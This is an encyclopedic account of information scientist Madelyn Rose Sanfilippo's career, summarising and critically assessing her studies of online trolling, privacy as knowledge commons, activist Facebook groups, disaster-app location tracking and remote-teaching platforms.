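# Madelyn Rose Sanfilippo: career and research from Indiana University to the University of Illinois

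## Doctoral training at Indiana University and the studies of online trolling

Madelyn Rose Sanfilippo is an information scientist who studies how laws, company policies, social norms and technical design together shape how people use technology. She works at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, whose School of Information Sciences announced her promotion to associate professor, effective 16 August 2026, in *Faculty receive promotions* (2026). She earned her first degree at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and her master's and doctorate at Indiana University Bloomington. She then held postdoctoral posts at New York University's Information Law Institute and, later, at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, which lists her for 2018 to 2020 in *Madelyn Sanfilippo*. She joined the Illinois faculty in 2020.

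Sanfilippo studies sociotechnical systems, which are technologies together with the people, organisations and rules that shape their use. An online forum, for example, includes its software, members and moderators, the company that runs it and everyone's habits. Governance covers everything that steers behaviour in such a system, including law, company policy, social norms, markets and software design. Written policy may not show how a system is actually governed. A forum's rules page can forbid insults while its moderators delete only threats, and members soon learn which standard is enforced. Scholars of institutions use the term "rules-in-use" for the rules people actually follow.

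### Two traditions in Bloomington

Sanfilippo's undergraduate subjects were environmental studies, international studies, political science and Spanish, according to *Madelyn Rose Sanfilippo*, her profile from Illinois's School of Information Sciences. She earned both of her graduate degrees in information science from Indiana's School of Informatics and Computing. She has continued to draw on two research traditions that were based at Indiana.

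One was social informatics, the study of how information technologies and their social settings shape each other. Fichman and Rosenbaum (2014), in *Social Informatics*, describe researchers of the early 1980s who saw computers changing how organisations worked and began to ask how this affected the people in them. Accounts of the field's origin usually start later, with a 1996 workshop at which Rob Kling and colleagues tried to gather this scattered work under one name. Kling taught at Indiana until his death in 2003. Pnina Fichman, Sanfilippo's regular co-author in these years, was directing the university's Rob Kling Center for Social Informatics by 2014, and her current Indiana profile, the Luddy School's *Pnina Fichman*, still lists her as director.

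Sanfilippo was a doctoral student when she and Fichman wrote a history of the field for the 2014 volume. They divided three decades of literature into four periods: foundational work in the 1980s, before North American scholars used the name; expansion up to 2000; a coherent stretch under Kling's influence; and diversification after he died. They ended by asking whether the field would expand or go extinct. They had already written *Multiculturalism and Information and Communication Technology*, which the bibliography *Madelyn Sanfilippo* dates to 2013. With Howard Rosenbaum, they later wrote *Social Informatics Evolving* (2015), a book-length history that sorted the field's literature by principles, approaches, concepts, topics and findings.

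Institutional analysis came from political science. Vincent and Elinor Ostrom founded a workshop at Indiana University in 1973, which the university describes as an interdisciplinary centre for the study of institutions, development policy, resource management and governance. Elinor Ostrom won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009. Sanfilippo is now an affiliate of the workshop. In *Rules of the game*, Allard and Sawyer (2018) give the sense of "institutions" that information scientists use: the formal and informal constraints that underlie people's exchanges, relationships and decisions, rather than buildings or organisations.

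Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development (IAD) framework is used to study how groups make and follow rules about something they share, such as a fishery or an irrigation canal. The analyst begins with an action situation, which covers who takes part, in what positions, which actions are open to them, what they know, and what they stand to gain or lose from each action. The physical or technical facts, the makeup of the community, and the rules-in-use all affect that situation. The analyst then follows what people do, judges the outcomes, and checks whether those outcomes lead the group to change its rules. The framework is more a checklist than a theory. It makes no predictions by itself, but researchers who apply it to different cases answer the same questions. It is useful in social informatics, where researchers expect context to matter, because it lists which parts of the context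 to record.

### Access to information and political participation

Indiana University lists Sanfilippo's dissertation in information science under 2016. *An Unequal Information Society* argues, as its subtitle indicates, that programmes meant to widen access to information contribute to inequality.

*Information rules as institutions shaping political participation* (Sanfilippo, 2016), a conference paper from the same year, examines a similar problem in politics. It starts from the puzzle that better access to information and information technology increases participation among people who are already politically engaged, but not among those who have not taken part before or who describe themselves as unengaged. If a lack of information kept people out, the unengaged should gain the most.

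Sanfilippo divided access into availability, awareness and ability to use. Information is available if a person could get it, but that person may not know it exists or may be unable to use it. If a county posted the papers for a budget hearing on its website, for example, it would increase availability for everybody. Awareness would probably rise most among residents who already follow the county's business, and the papers would be most useful to people who have read a budget before. Measuring access only by whether the papers were posted would make it look equal, even if turnout at the hearing was unequal.

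She compared these dimensions across levels of participation, which she measured by political consciousness, contributions of resources, institutionalised actions and activity in public forums. The title alludes to the IAD framework, in which Ostrom sorted rules into seven kinds, including information rules, which determine who may or must know what. In this framework, a gap in awareness results partly from rules that somebody could change, though another researcher might attribute it to apathy.

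The analysis was preliminary and produced a research agenda with hypotheses to test. Interest in politics may instead drive both the search for information and the decision to take part, in which case better information rules would do little for people who do not care to look. Telling the two explanations apart would take a change in access that reached both engaged and unengaged people, whatever they were looking for.

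### Ten students on trolling

Sanfilippo's studies of trolling also concern unwritten rules, though these are closer to manners. She carried out the studies with Fichman and Shengnan Yang, also of Indiana, and published them after moving to New York University. The fullest account is *Multidimensionality of online trolling behaviors*, which appeared online in December 2017. Most earlier scholars had written about trolling from its targets' perspective and defined it roughly as feigning sincerity to start a pointless quarrel. The team suspected that students used the word much more broadly.

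They used mailing lists and social media to recruit ten students at a large public university in North America. Eight were men, seven were undergraduates, and two came from abroad. The team ran two focus groups and four follow-up interviews in May and June 2015. Participants first answered general questions, such as how they would explain a troll to someone who had never heard of one. They then looked at seven printed screenshots of incidents that community members or outsiders had called trolling. Finally, they talked about their own experiences as trolls, targets or onlookers.

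Two coders labelled the transcripts, one of whom had also collected data and drafted the codebook. Working on one focus group, they revised the definitions until they agreed more than 95 per cent of the time on every code, with values of Cohen's kappa between 0.81 and 1. Kappa corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The correction matters for rare codes. If each coder applies a code to a tenth of the responses, chance alone yields 82 per cent agreement, so a raw score of 95 per cent gives a kappa of only 0.72. The reported values are therefore good, and they mean that two people could apply the codes in the same way, at least on the transcript they had used to settle the definitions. They do not measure whether the codes are the right ones.

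The students distinguished trolls, whom they saw as committed and often mean, from trolling, which they thought most people do now and then, usually for a laugh. "Trolling is for everyone," one student insisted. Only one described sustained trolling, which involved joining large groups to pester people who broadcast their games on the streaming site Twitch.

The team used these conversations to define four types of behaviour, based on whether it was serious or humorous and whether it was trolling. Serious trolling is deliberately provocative and feigns sincerity, but expresses a real opinion. Humorous trolling is deliberate and repeated provocation for enjoyment. Humorous non-trolling may also be repetitive, satirical and provocative, but does not feign sincerity. Serious non-trolling is sincere. A real extremist's behaviour is therefore serious non-trolling, while parodying extremists and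 pretending to be sincere is serious trolling.

Seven dimensions came up when participants explained why something did or did not count:

| Dimension | Meaning | Participants who raised it, of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Provocativeness | Baits others or stirs up conflict | 10 |
| Repetition | Recurs | 10 |
| Serious opinion | Conveys a view on a serious or social matter | 10 |
| Intentionality | Planned to come out as it does | 9 |
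| Satire | Appears to state one view, often extreme, while humour or exaggeration conveys another | 9 |
| Pseudo-sincerity | Gives the impression of a motive opposed to the real one | 6 |
| Representativeness | Reflects public opinion on the matter | 6 |

The team linked dimensions to types using formal concept analysis, a mathematical method for finding which features go together in a table of cases. It produces, among other results, implications of the form "whatever has A and B also has C". Pseudo-sincerity was the only dimension unique to trolling. Every participant mentioned provocation, but it occurred in all four types, so it cannot be used to identify a troll.

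The counts do not fit this result well. Sanfilippo and colleagues write that 90 to 100 per cent of participants invoked the dimensions, but their own tally gives six of ten for two of the seven dimensions, including pseudo-sincerity. Four of the ten students therefore never raised the one feature that is supposed to set trolling apart. The concept analysis is also inconsistent, tying representativeness to serious trolling in one passage and to serious non-trolling alone in another. An implication of this kind holds as long as no case in the table contradicts it, and a table built from ten people's answers has few cases that could.

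The authors defended their small sample as a deliberate choice. They wanted to find concepts worth testing later, and they cited methodological work which holds that close analysis of rich accounts from fewer than twenty people suits that purpose. They made no claim to generalise, and they left weights out of their diagrams to avoid suggesting quantities. They answered the concern that focus groups encourage conformity by saying that they wanted to study shared perceptions, and that follow-up interviews let people add to what the group had said. They also gave word counts to show that nobody was silenced, but these are hard to believe. Each participant in the longer, ninety-minute group supposedly contributed at least 7,614 words. If the ten students were split evenly between the groups, that is over 400 words a minute.

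The defence mostly works for the typology, because ten talkative people are enough to show that a distinction exists and that some students use it. But the team interviewed only students, so the interviews can't show that students see trolling differently from older people. That conclusion relies on published work and on what the students believed about older people.

Later research gives the dimensions some support. *The Collective Trolling Lifecycle* examined 60 videos, each representing a country, that mocked Donald Trump's 2017 inauguration speech, and found repetition, provocation, pseudo-sincerity and satire in all of them. But the sample contained only trolling, so the result cannot show that these traits distinguish trolling from anything else. Velez, Yu and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing how people make that distinction in *Trolling is in the Eye of the Beholder*, an experiment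 in which participants judged staged gameplay containing cues to a player's motives.

### Advice to moderators

*Managing Online Trolling*, a conference paper by Sanfilippo, Yang and Fichman published in January 2017, presents the team's recommendations for handling trolls. It too reports two focus groups and four interviews with ten students, including two women and three graduates, who discussed seven printed cases. The kappa values also match, so the two papers almost certainly draw on the same ten people and should count as one body of evidence. *Trolling here, there, and everywhere* (2017), a third article by the same team, concerns perceptions of trolling in different contexts and should not be assumed to use an independent sample.

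The students' advice on handling trolls depended on the platform. A small forum can ban a troll's internet address, but one participant pointed out that anyone can open a new account on Facebook or Twitter. Ignoring trolls works in simple cases. Outwitting them works for people who know what they are doing, but makes things worse when others try it. One student admired the tribunal in the game *League of Legends*, where players reviewed reports against other players for small rewards and the system checked each reviewer's verdicts against the group's. The tribunal was a form of governance in the broad sense, since players decided cases by their own norms and the software organised the judging.

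Another student thought the most devastating response was to find and post a troll's real name. The authors endorse unmasking as a suitable deterrent for deviant behaviour. Their discussion of ethics covers censorship and free speech, but not the danger that an amateur investigator names the wrong person or exposes a correctly identified troll to harassment by a crowd.

The students' most striking answers were about political trolling. In 2012 commenters flooded the Facebook page of Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, with mock requests for gynaecological advice after he spoke in favour of a restrictive abortion bill. The students generally felt that Perry had brought it on himself. One advised a public apology, and another would have deleted the comments and posted a calmer message, but nobody proposed penalties for the trolls. Sanfilippo and colleagues conclude that moderators should not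 treat all trolling as deviant, and that ideological trolling can open up public debate. They also concede that the students might have judged differently if the political sides had been reversed, although the group included both liberals and conservatives. The study cannot settle this because it included only one political case.

Some participants cited the First Amendment as a reason for platforms to leave trolls' comments up. This is legally mistaken, because the amendment restrains government and not private companies, but it is useful evidence of the norm these students expected a platform to honour.

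### The trolling book and its reception

Fichman and Sanfilippo had already set out much of this in *Online Trolling and Its Perpetrators* (2016). The book also draws on focus groups with students and discusses some of the same incidents, including the Perry page and a satirical Amazon review of the King James Bible, so it adds little independent support for the later papers. Steinhauer (2017), reviewing the book for the *International Journal of Communication*, praised its case studies, near-exhaustive coverage of past scholarship and effort to present the trolls' side. She also called it "analytically underwhelming", objecting that it lists many kinds of troll but assigns nearly the same motives to each, and so does not rule out the simpler idea that trolls just want to wreak havoc.

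That criticism applies less to the later typology, which uses motives to distinguish some types of trolling, associating enjoyment with humorous trolling but not with serious trolling. Steinhauer also objected that the harm trolls do far outweighs any good, and found it difficult to appreciate the virtues of trolling alongside the public abuse of the comedian Leslie Jones. The students in the focus groups would probably have called that abuse bullying, and Steinhauer herself blamed it on "cyberbullies". Her objection therefore depends on how closely trolling and bullying are related, and the students were more confident than she was that they could tell them apart.

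## Postdoctoral work on privacy at New York University and Princeton

Privacy was Sanfilippo's main subject in both of her postdoctoral posts. The first was at the Information Law Institute, a research centre in New York University's law school. The NYU Information Law Institute (2016) advertised one-year fellowships starting that autumn, with a possible second year, and preferred applicants who worked on privacy, the ethics and politics of data, or cybersecurity. According to her Tow Center biography, she was due to move to Princeton in autumn 2018, which would fit a two-year fellowship that began in 2016. There she joined the Center for Information Technology Policy, where computer scientists and social scientists study how digital technology affects public life.

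Katherine Strandburg, her most frequent co-author in these years, became the New York institute's faculty director in July 2016, according to Justia's *Katherine Jo Strandburg*. Strandburg was a physicist before she turned to law, and she writes on patents, innovation and privacy. Brett Frischmann, a law professor at Villanova University, had written *Infrastructure: The Social Value of Shared Resources* (2012). He, Strandburg and Michael Madison had edited *Governing Knowledge Commons* (2014) and *Governing Medical Knowledge Commons* (2017), which collect case studies of communities that share research, data and ideas. The NYU Information Law Institute's *People* lists Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher now at Cornell Tech, as its former director and the founder of its Privacy Research Group. Sanfilippo worked with members of that group.

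As a fellow of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, she also had a side project on news with Yafit Lev-Aretz, another postdoctoral fellow at the institute. Lev-Aretz studied the rules that private companies set for themselves, according to the Tow Center's *Yafit Lev-Aretz*. Together they examined how push notifications and personalised news manipulate readers and add to anxiety about the media, and what this might mean for an informed electorate. The University of Illinois School of Information Sciences' *Sanfilippo to join iSchool faculty* also lists a past affiliation with AI Now, a New York institute that studies the social consequences of artificial intelligence. According to CITP, she was already studying the governance of AI at New York University.

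### Contextual integrity and knowledge commons

Most of this work uses Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity. She defines privacy as the flow of personal information that suits its social context, rather than as secrecy. Five parameters describe a flow: whom the information is about (the subject), who sends it, who receives it, its type, and the terms on which it passes (the transmission principle). A patient who tells her doctor about her depression is both subject and sender, and the transmission principle is confidentiality. If the doctor tells the patient's employer, the information is the same, but the recipient and the terms have changed, and the flow breaks the norms of medicine.

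Nissenbaum judges a new practice in three steps. She first checks whether it departs from the established norms of its context, since a departure initially counts against it. She then considers its effect on wider values such as autonomy and freedom, and finally whether it serves the purposes of the context. A hospital that starts sending scans to an outside specialist might break an old norm and still pass because the change helps patients.

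A knowledge commons is a community's arrangement for sharing and managing information or knowledge. Examples include Wikipedia and registries in which patients with a rare disease pool their medical records for research. Frischmann, Madison and Strandburg adapted the IAD framework to such cases and called the result the Governing Knowledge Commons (GKC) framework. The adaptation was necessary because knowledge, unlike fish, is not depleted by use, and because a community usually has to create it first, so the community and its resource often develop together.

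An analyst using the GKC framework works through four groups of questions:

1. Background: which laws, customs and values surround the community? For the patient registry, these include health privacy law and medical ethics.
2. Attributes: what do people pool, who are the members, and what are they trying to achieve?
3. Governance: in which recurring situations do people make decisions, who makes them, which formal and informal rules apply, and what happens to someone who breaks one?
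4. Patterns and outcomes: who benefits, who bears the costs, and do members and outsiders accept the results as legitimate?

As in the IAD framework, outcomes in turn affect the rules. If patients learn that a drug company has obtained their records, some may leave the registry, and the researchers may have to change its rules to win them back.

### *Privacy as Commons*

*Privacy as Commons* (Frischmann, Sanfilippo and Strandburg, 2018) joined the two approaches, which Sanfilippo combines in later work under the name GKC-CI. Many terms in one approach have direct equivalents in the other. Information types correspond to the resources in a commons, senders and recipients to its members, and transmission principles to its rules-in-use.

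Nissenbaum takes a context's norms largely as given, so an analyst can compare a flow of information with the norms of medicine without asking who set them. The main addition by Frischmann and his co-authors was to ask who makes the rules, whether anyone follows the written version, and whether the process is legitimate. They assessed legitimacy by whether members accept the procedure, whether it takes account of outsiders whom the rules affect, and whether laws and norms from outside respond to members' interests.

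They argued that procedure matters most where contexts overlap or people disagree about values. For instance, a patients' support group on a commercial social network mixes health care, friendship and advertising, which have conflicting norms. People who cannot agree on which information flows are right may still agree on who should decide. But a fair procedure can produce a bad rule, and they conceded that the GKC framework has no standard for recognising one. They said that settling disputes over values would take ethical analysis as well as case studies.

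To try out the idea, they re-analysed fourteen published cases that involved personal information and that other researchers had studied as commons. They sorted the rules in each case using a grammar that Elinor Ostrom had devised with Sue Crawford. In this grammar, "Contributors use pseudonyms" is a strategy, "Contributors must use pseudonyms" is a norm because it adds an obligation, and the norm becomes a rule if it carries a penalty, such as removal from the site. They also coded the privacy concerns in each case using the legal scholar Daniel Solove's four categories: collecting information, processing it, spreading it, and intruding on people.

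Three patterns emerged, which differed in where the rules came from. In public-driven commons, anyone may contribute and the crowd shapes the rules over time. One example is Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers classify galaxies for astronomers. The consortium that runs it reserves the right to allow some commercial uses, but the volunteers strongly object to them, so the written rule differs from the one followed in practice. In member-driven commons, a limited group sets its own rules. This was the most common pattern, with ten cases as varied as biobanks, early aviation clubs and the US Congress. In imposed commons, a few powerful parties set the rules. For example, publicly funded genome researchers have to deposit their data even if they object to the terms.

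The authors found work-arounds in the public-driven and member-driven cases but few in the imposed ones. This contrast is tentative evidence at best, because the imposed pattern is based on only two cases, both biomedical databases. The original researchers had not set out to study privacy, and the authors warned that the published cases lean towards commons that succeeded. Disputes over legitimacy are therefore probably more common than they are in the sample.

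### Activists in public Facebook groups

Sanfilippo and Strandburg next applied the combined framework to new data from three protest movements that opposed the Trump administration in early 2017. The Women's March drew between three and five million people worldwide on 21 January. In the Day Without Immigrants on 16 February, immigrants and their supporters withdrew from the economy to show how much it depended on them. About a million people joined the March for Science on 22 April. All three movements organised through public Facebook groups, which were open to employers and immigration officers as well as supporters.

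Sanfilippo and Strandburg (2021), in *Privacy Governing Knowledge in Public Facebook Groups for Political Activism*, collected 494,911 posts from 21 groups, of which 56,440 concerned privacy, information flows or the making and legitimacy of rules. They also held 24 interviews, including one with a decision-maker from each group, and received 30 survey replies, 27 of them from the March for Science. The movements handled personal information quite differently:

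| Movement | Groups | Posts | Contact lists | Personal stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day Without Immigrants | 8 | 4,352 | Not shared with outside organisations | No identities linked to immigration status |
| March for Science | 6 | 294,201 | Shared with supporting organisations | Well-known scientists named, junior ones kept in the background |
| Women's March | 7 | 196,358 | Not shared with partner organisations | Few strict rules, with reliance on safety in numbers |

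An organiser who had worked on both a women's march and a science march attributed the difference to trust. The organiser said that scientists are respected professionals and tend to trust institutions, while people with a history of suffering discrimination do not. The New York City Women's March did the most to protect marchers' privacy. It registered them through the ticketing site Eventbrite, where they could give a false name and a temporary email address. After the march, it asked who wanted to stay in touch, then destroyed the original database.

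The clearest example of an unwritten rule concerned photographs. Decision-makers in 19 of the 21 groups said that nobody should share a picture from an event without permission from everyone in the picture. Only nine groups included this in their FAQs, and none stated it clearly as a rule on its public page.

Organisers enforced their rules by scolding people and deleting posts. In the immigrants' groups, members who revealed someone's immigration status were reprimanded publicly or privately and had their posts deleted. Of the 4,352 posts from these groups, 406 (about 9 per cent) no longer had readable text. Sanfilippo and Strandburg treat these as moderators' deletions, but the data show only that the text was gone, and some members may have removed their own posts. Moderation also annoyed well-meaning members, who learned of a rule only when their post disappeared.

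Deleted posts left traces, because Facebook kept each one's time and identification number and let outsiders download them. The researchers could sometimes work out what a missing post had been about from the surviving replies. Anyone else with the same access could have done this, including the immigration authorities whom members feared.

Facebook's design caused other problems. Some organisers had created event pages as individuals, and then could not add enough administrators or move their members to a better kind of page. Several shared passwords as a result. Organisers across the movements distrusted the company, but most saw no alternative because their audience was there. They moved sensitive conversations elsewhere, and the immigrants' groups in particular used encrypted messaging.

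Privacy fears also affected who appeared in the data. *Public Facebook Groups for Political Activism* (Sanfilippo and Strandburg, 2021), a book chapter on the same groups, compares Eventbrite registrations with estimated attendance. Registrations equalled roughly a third of attendance at immigrants' demonstrations (about 1,280 against some 3,940), about half at the women's marches and over four-fifths at the science marches. Sanfilippo and Strandburg think fear of leaving an online record is a plausible reason for the difference, though not the only one. Interviews support this explanation, since some organisers had taken public roles on behalf of undocumented relatives who would not go on social media.

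The researchers recruited through Facebook, so the study reached the most cautious people least. Their finding that members mostly accepted how organisers ran the groups is therefore weak evidence about those who stayed away. The interviews may also have prompted some of the reasoning they recorded. One interviewee said that loose ties between groups protected people's privacy, but added that the idea had come up while talking and that the group had never decided on it. Unlike the trolling team, the researchers did not test whether two coders would label the material alike. The study provides good evidence of what organisers did, such as destroying a list, but weaker evidence of why they did it.

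Sanfilippo was a fellow of the Information Law Institute during this research, and *Public Facebook Groups for Political Activism* acknowledges Microsoft's funding of the fellowship programme. She and Strandburg also wrote a companion article on participation in the three movements, but it draws on the same cases and so is not separate confirmation.

### Where disaster apps send people's locations

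The activists could only guess what Facebook did with their data. In her main study from Princeton, *Disaster privacy/privacy disaster* (2020), Sanfilippo worked with people who could record data as it left a phone. She and her co-authors, Yan Shvartzshnaider, Irwin Reyes, Nissenbaum and Serge Egelman, tested 15 Android apps that news articles and app stores had recommended for emergencies. The National Security Agency funded the work.

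Emergencies are a hard case for privacy because people want more information to flow. Someone trapped by a flood wants rescuers to know where she is. Sanfilippo told the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences (2020) that "these contexts have unique norms" and that the information is sensitive. The team's opening example was a breach by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) that affected 2.3 million survivors of hurricanes and wildfires. FEMA was allowed to send a contractor some information for arranging shelter, but it also sent 20 unnecessary items, including home addresses and bank details. In Nissenbaum's terms, the sender and recipient were acceptable, but the types of information and the transmission principle were not.

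The team first annotated the apps' privacy policies and the relevant federal rules, marking the five parameters of each flow that the policies and rules permitted. It then ran the apps on a modified version of Android that logged each request for sensitive data and intercepted everything the phone transmitted, even when encrypted. The researchers knew exactly what data their test phones held, so they could recognise it in the traffic. Finally, they tried every location setting by hand to check complaints that tracking continued after users had switched it off.

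Thirteen apps collected the phone's location as soon as the testers opened them, according to the detailed results, although the abstract gives twelve. Seven apps passed it on. Of the 142 outside parties that received any data, 34 received location data. Most of this traffic came from three weather apps, The Weather Channel, MyRadar, and Storm Tracker: NOAA Weather Radar.

With location services switched off, five apps, including both from the American Red Cross, kept using the last location they had. The other ten stopped showing local information, but two of them, My Hurricane Tracker and My Earthquake Alerts, continued to track the phone in real time, even though their users would have had good reason to think tracking had stopped.

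The team then compared each app's behaviour with its own policy and with federal rules:

| Consistent with own policy | Consistent with federal rules | Apps |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | FEMA; National Weather Service No Ad; NOAA UHD Radar & NWS Alerts |
| No | Yes, or exempt | My Hurricane Tracker; My Earthquake Alerts; MyRadar; Storm Tracker Weather Radar; The Weather Channel; Weather Underground |
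| Yes | No | Dark Sky; Global Storms; NOAA Weather Radar Live & Alerts; Storm Tracker: NOAA Weather Radar |
| No | No | Red Cross Emergency; Red Cross Hurricane |

The Red Cross result is the most serious, because under FEMA's rules the organisation is a trusted partner with limits on what it may pass on. Both of its apps sent the user's location to the photo-sharing site Flickr when opened. Its privacy policy contained nothing about Flickr or location data. The test cannot show what Flickr did with the information or whether the Red Cross knew about the transfer.

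The verdict on the four apps that broke only federal rules is less convincing. Sanfilippo and colleagues acknowledge that those rules bind only a small share of disaster apps. They excuse My Hurricane Tracker because its developer is not a federal partner. Global Storms, formerly called NOAA Now, is also a commercial product, but they fault it for posing as a government service. The complaint about deception is fair, but deception does not make the app subject to FEMA's directives. They also write that NOAA Weather Radar Live & Alerts departed from its own policy, which contradicts their own classification of the app.

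The researchers also ran a smaller test of what happens to personal data after an emergency ends. In 2018, during Hurricanes Florence and Michael, they registered ten invented people with the Red Cross's Safe and Well service, which lets relatives look up survivors. In June 2019 they could still find those who had kept the app, using a name and either a phone number or a home address. Those who had deleted it no longer appeared in the service, but their home addresses remained. Only one of the 15 apps, from a developer subject to European data protection law, had a clear explanation of when it would stop keeping personal data. The team recommended that policies for disaster data specify where and when each flow of information may occur.

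The authors often describe these flows as violations of users' reasonable expectations. They inferred those expectations from policies, regulations and app reviews, and left it to later research to ask users. They recorded the transmissions themselves, so the gaps they found between policy and practice do not depend on that inference.

### The 2021 book and its limits

Sanfilippo, Frischmann and Strandburg brought the commons work together in *Governing Privacy in Knowledge Commons*, which Cambridge University Press published in 2021, after Sanfilippo had moved to Illinois. The book combines the 2018 re-analysis with nine new case studies, whose subjects include mental health chatbots, universities' use of student data and internet-connected devices. Sanfilippo said in the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences' *Sanfilippo edits book on privacy* that one of the book's biggest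 insights was "how important the legitimacy of governance is relative to privacy".

In the conclusion (*Privacy as Knowledge Commons Governance*), Sanfilippo, Strandburg and Frischmann revise the three patterns with two ideas from the economist Albert Hirschman. People dissatisfied with an organisation can complain (voice) or leave (exit). Member-driven governance becomes "voice-shaped", because participants help to make the rules. Public-driven governance becomes "exit-shaped", because whoever makes the rules must keep contributors from leaving. Governance is imposed when people have neither option. The Facebook groups fit all three descriptions. Active members had a voice, many latecomers could only accept the rules or stay out, and everyone was subject to Facebook's design.

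The new cases also showed that the people whom personal information describes may not belong to the group that governs it. University staff, for example, can run a well-ordered commons of student data in which students have no say. Patients made similar complaints about earlier medical consortia of doctors and researchers, and the US National Institutes of Health made patient representation a condition of funding for its rare disease network.

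Sanfilippo and colleagues base their classification on whether participation is "meaningfully voluntary", which requires real alternatives and a sufficient grasp of the consequences. They admit that this test may be flawed, since companies can shape people's preferences and beliefs, and that they do not yet know what makes exit or voice meaningful in a given setting. In the Facebook study, organisers said they had no alternative to the platform, yet they moved registration and private discussion elsewhere, so two analysts could reasonably disagree about how far Facebook imposed its rules.

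They also wanted more studies of exit-shaped commons, and suggested consumer DNA-testing companies such as 23andMe. Customers choose to send in a sample but may not fully understand what the company will do with it. Each sample also contains information about relatives who had no part in the choice.

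## The faculty post at Illinois and the studies of teaching software and smart intersections

Sanfilippo became an assistant professor at Illinois in August 2020. When the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences announced the appointment, she said she wanted to understand "why governance often fails or leads to unexpected outcomes" and why people's experiences with technology are so unequal. She said this often meant comparing laws and regulations with the data that platforms actually move and with what users report in interviews and surveys. According to the school, her promotion in August 2026 came with indefinite tenure.

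### The lab, teaching and the commons workshop

At Illinois she runs the Governance Lab on Sociotechnical Systems, which works on privacy, shared data and inequality. In a co-written 2023 text quoted on the lab's website, she argues that the parts of governance change at different speeds. Software changes quickly while regulation tends to follow earlier choices, so at any given time there are gaps between them.

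Sanfilippo directed Chang Liu's dissertation, defended in June 2022, on furniture manufacturers at the margins of China's economic reform. The Governance Lab on Sociotechnical Systems lists three more doctorates in 2025: Zak Kilhoffer's on standards for managing the risks of AI, Kyrie Zhou's on software accessibility, and Smirity Kaushik's on trust, safety and privacy in social media. Another doctoral student, Kyra Abrams, compared public access to court records in California and Illinois. She concluded that states should rethink their rules, because developers increasingly use the records to train algorithms, which can spread and worsen biases.

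Sanfilippo teaches two required courses, one for undergraduates on the social aspects of information technology and one for master's students on sociotechnical systems. She also designed two electives on data governance, IS 390 for undergraduates and IS 524 for graduate students. Data governance concerns who in an organisation may collect, use, share and delete data, and under what rules. The Association for Information Science and Technology (ASIS&T) chose her for its 2026 Outstanding Information Science Teacher Award, according to ASIS&T's *Sanfilippo to Receive Outstanding Information Science Teacher Award*. One doctoral student, who had spent more than ten years as a knowledge manager in international development, said her teaching revealed gaps in how information science works with communities and governments.

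She is also co-principal investigator of the Workshop on Governing Knowledge Commons and edits the related book series, Cambridge Studies on Governing Knowledge Commons. Her collaborators there are mostly people she worked with in her New York years. IASC's *Sanfilippo, Madelyn Rose* (2025) lists her as co-chair, with Madison, Frischmann and Strandburg, of a conference panel for younger scholars on who gets to take part in governing a commons and who is left out. In *Governing knowledge commons in information science*, Uba and Sanfilippo (2025) found that researchers in her own field, information science, mention knowledge commons as a concept more than they use the theory for analysis.

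### Remote teaching in the pandemic

In 2020 universities moved their teaching onto video and messaging platforms, most of them built for other customers. *Virtual Classrooms and Real Harms* (Cohney, Teixeira and colleagues, 2020) examined the consequences for privacy and security. Its seven authors, most of them at Princeton, included Sanfilippo and Yan Shvartzshnaider, who had worked with her on the disaster apps. The final version appeared as a conference paper in August 2021.

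The team surveyed 49 instructors, recruited through a public Slack group and a social media post, and 14 administrators. Twenty-five instructors had concerns about privacy or security. Fifteen worried that supposedly private chats or videos were not private, and nine worried that outsiders could get into their classes. Some instructors wanted cameras left on, which could conflict with students' interest in keeping their homes out of view. Eight administrators said their universities had no formal process for choosing a new platform. Some instructors adopted free software on their own, so no university contract covered it.

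The researchers then looked at 23 platforms, including Zoom, Slack, Canvas and Microsoft Teams. These were covered by 18 privacy policies, because some companies use one policy for several products. Eight policies allowed the company to share personal information with advertisers and marketers, and only two ruled out sharing beyond what the law required. Seven let the company collect information about users from social media. Twelve permitted location tracking according to the paper's main text, though a summary table gives ten.

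The law did little to limit these practices. The team coded 129 state laws on educational privacy and found that legislators had written them mainly for schools rather than universities. None gave students or their guardians the right to sue a company that broke the rules. State attorneys general, who had limited resources, had to enforce the laws.

Universities could get better terms by negotiating. The researchers read 50 publicly available data protection addenda, contracts that limit what a company may do with a customer's data. Zoom's obligations to the University of Virginia, for example, continue after the contract ends, until Zoom has returned or securely destroyed all the university's data. Zoom also agreed to let the University of Illinois host the platform itself. Connecticut negotiated one agreement that covers all its public institutions.

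Cohney and colleagues conclude that such contracts are a powerful way to change how platforms handle data. They show that companies promise more in these contracts than in their standard policies. They did not compare what happened to data under a contract with what happened to data from a free account, so they could not check whether companies kept the promises.

The team tested seven desktop programs directly by capturing network traffic during video calls. Only BlueJeans and Slack contacted other companies' servers. This is consistent with the permissive privacy policies, because a company can pass data on from its own servers, which this kind of test cannot detect. The team also counted publicly reported security flaws. Cisco's WebEx Teams had 15 and Zoom had 11, although Zoom had attracted most of the bad press. The authors warn that such counts partly reflect how hard people have looked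 for flaws. Serious flaws in Jitsi and Slack came to light during the study but still had no entry in the public database when the team wrote the paper.

The paper's recommendations are mostly about what to do after a university chooses a product. Universities should regularly ask instructors and students about their concerns, then negotiate specific terms on local hosting, sharing and data use. The authors argue that universities do not need a complex review before they buy, because many problems appear only in use. Regulators should penalise companies that break the rules and set minimum security standards like those for financial institutions. Nobody should treat a product's popularity as a sign that it is secure.

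The surveys were small, and the team did not ask students directly. However, a separate study supports the instructors' reports of which products universities use. Fiebig and colleagues measured universities' use of cloud services from internet data in *Heads in the Clouds* (2021) and found similar results.

### GKC-CI and one rule about student data

The team had coded policies, laws and contracts with an early version of GKC-CI, which combines contextual integrity with the GKC framework. Shvartzshnaider, Sanfilippo and Apthorpe (2022) presented it as a general framework in *GKC-CI*. They argued that people who design privacy technology need to know which practices users accept, what influences their views, and how norms change. Noah Apthorpe is at Colgate University, and Shvartzshnaider had moved to York University in Canada by 2022.

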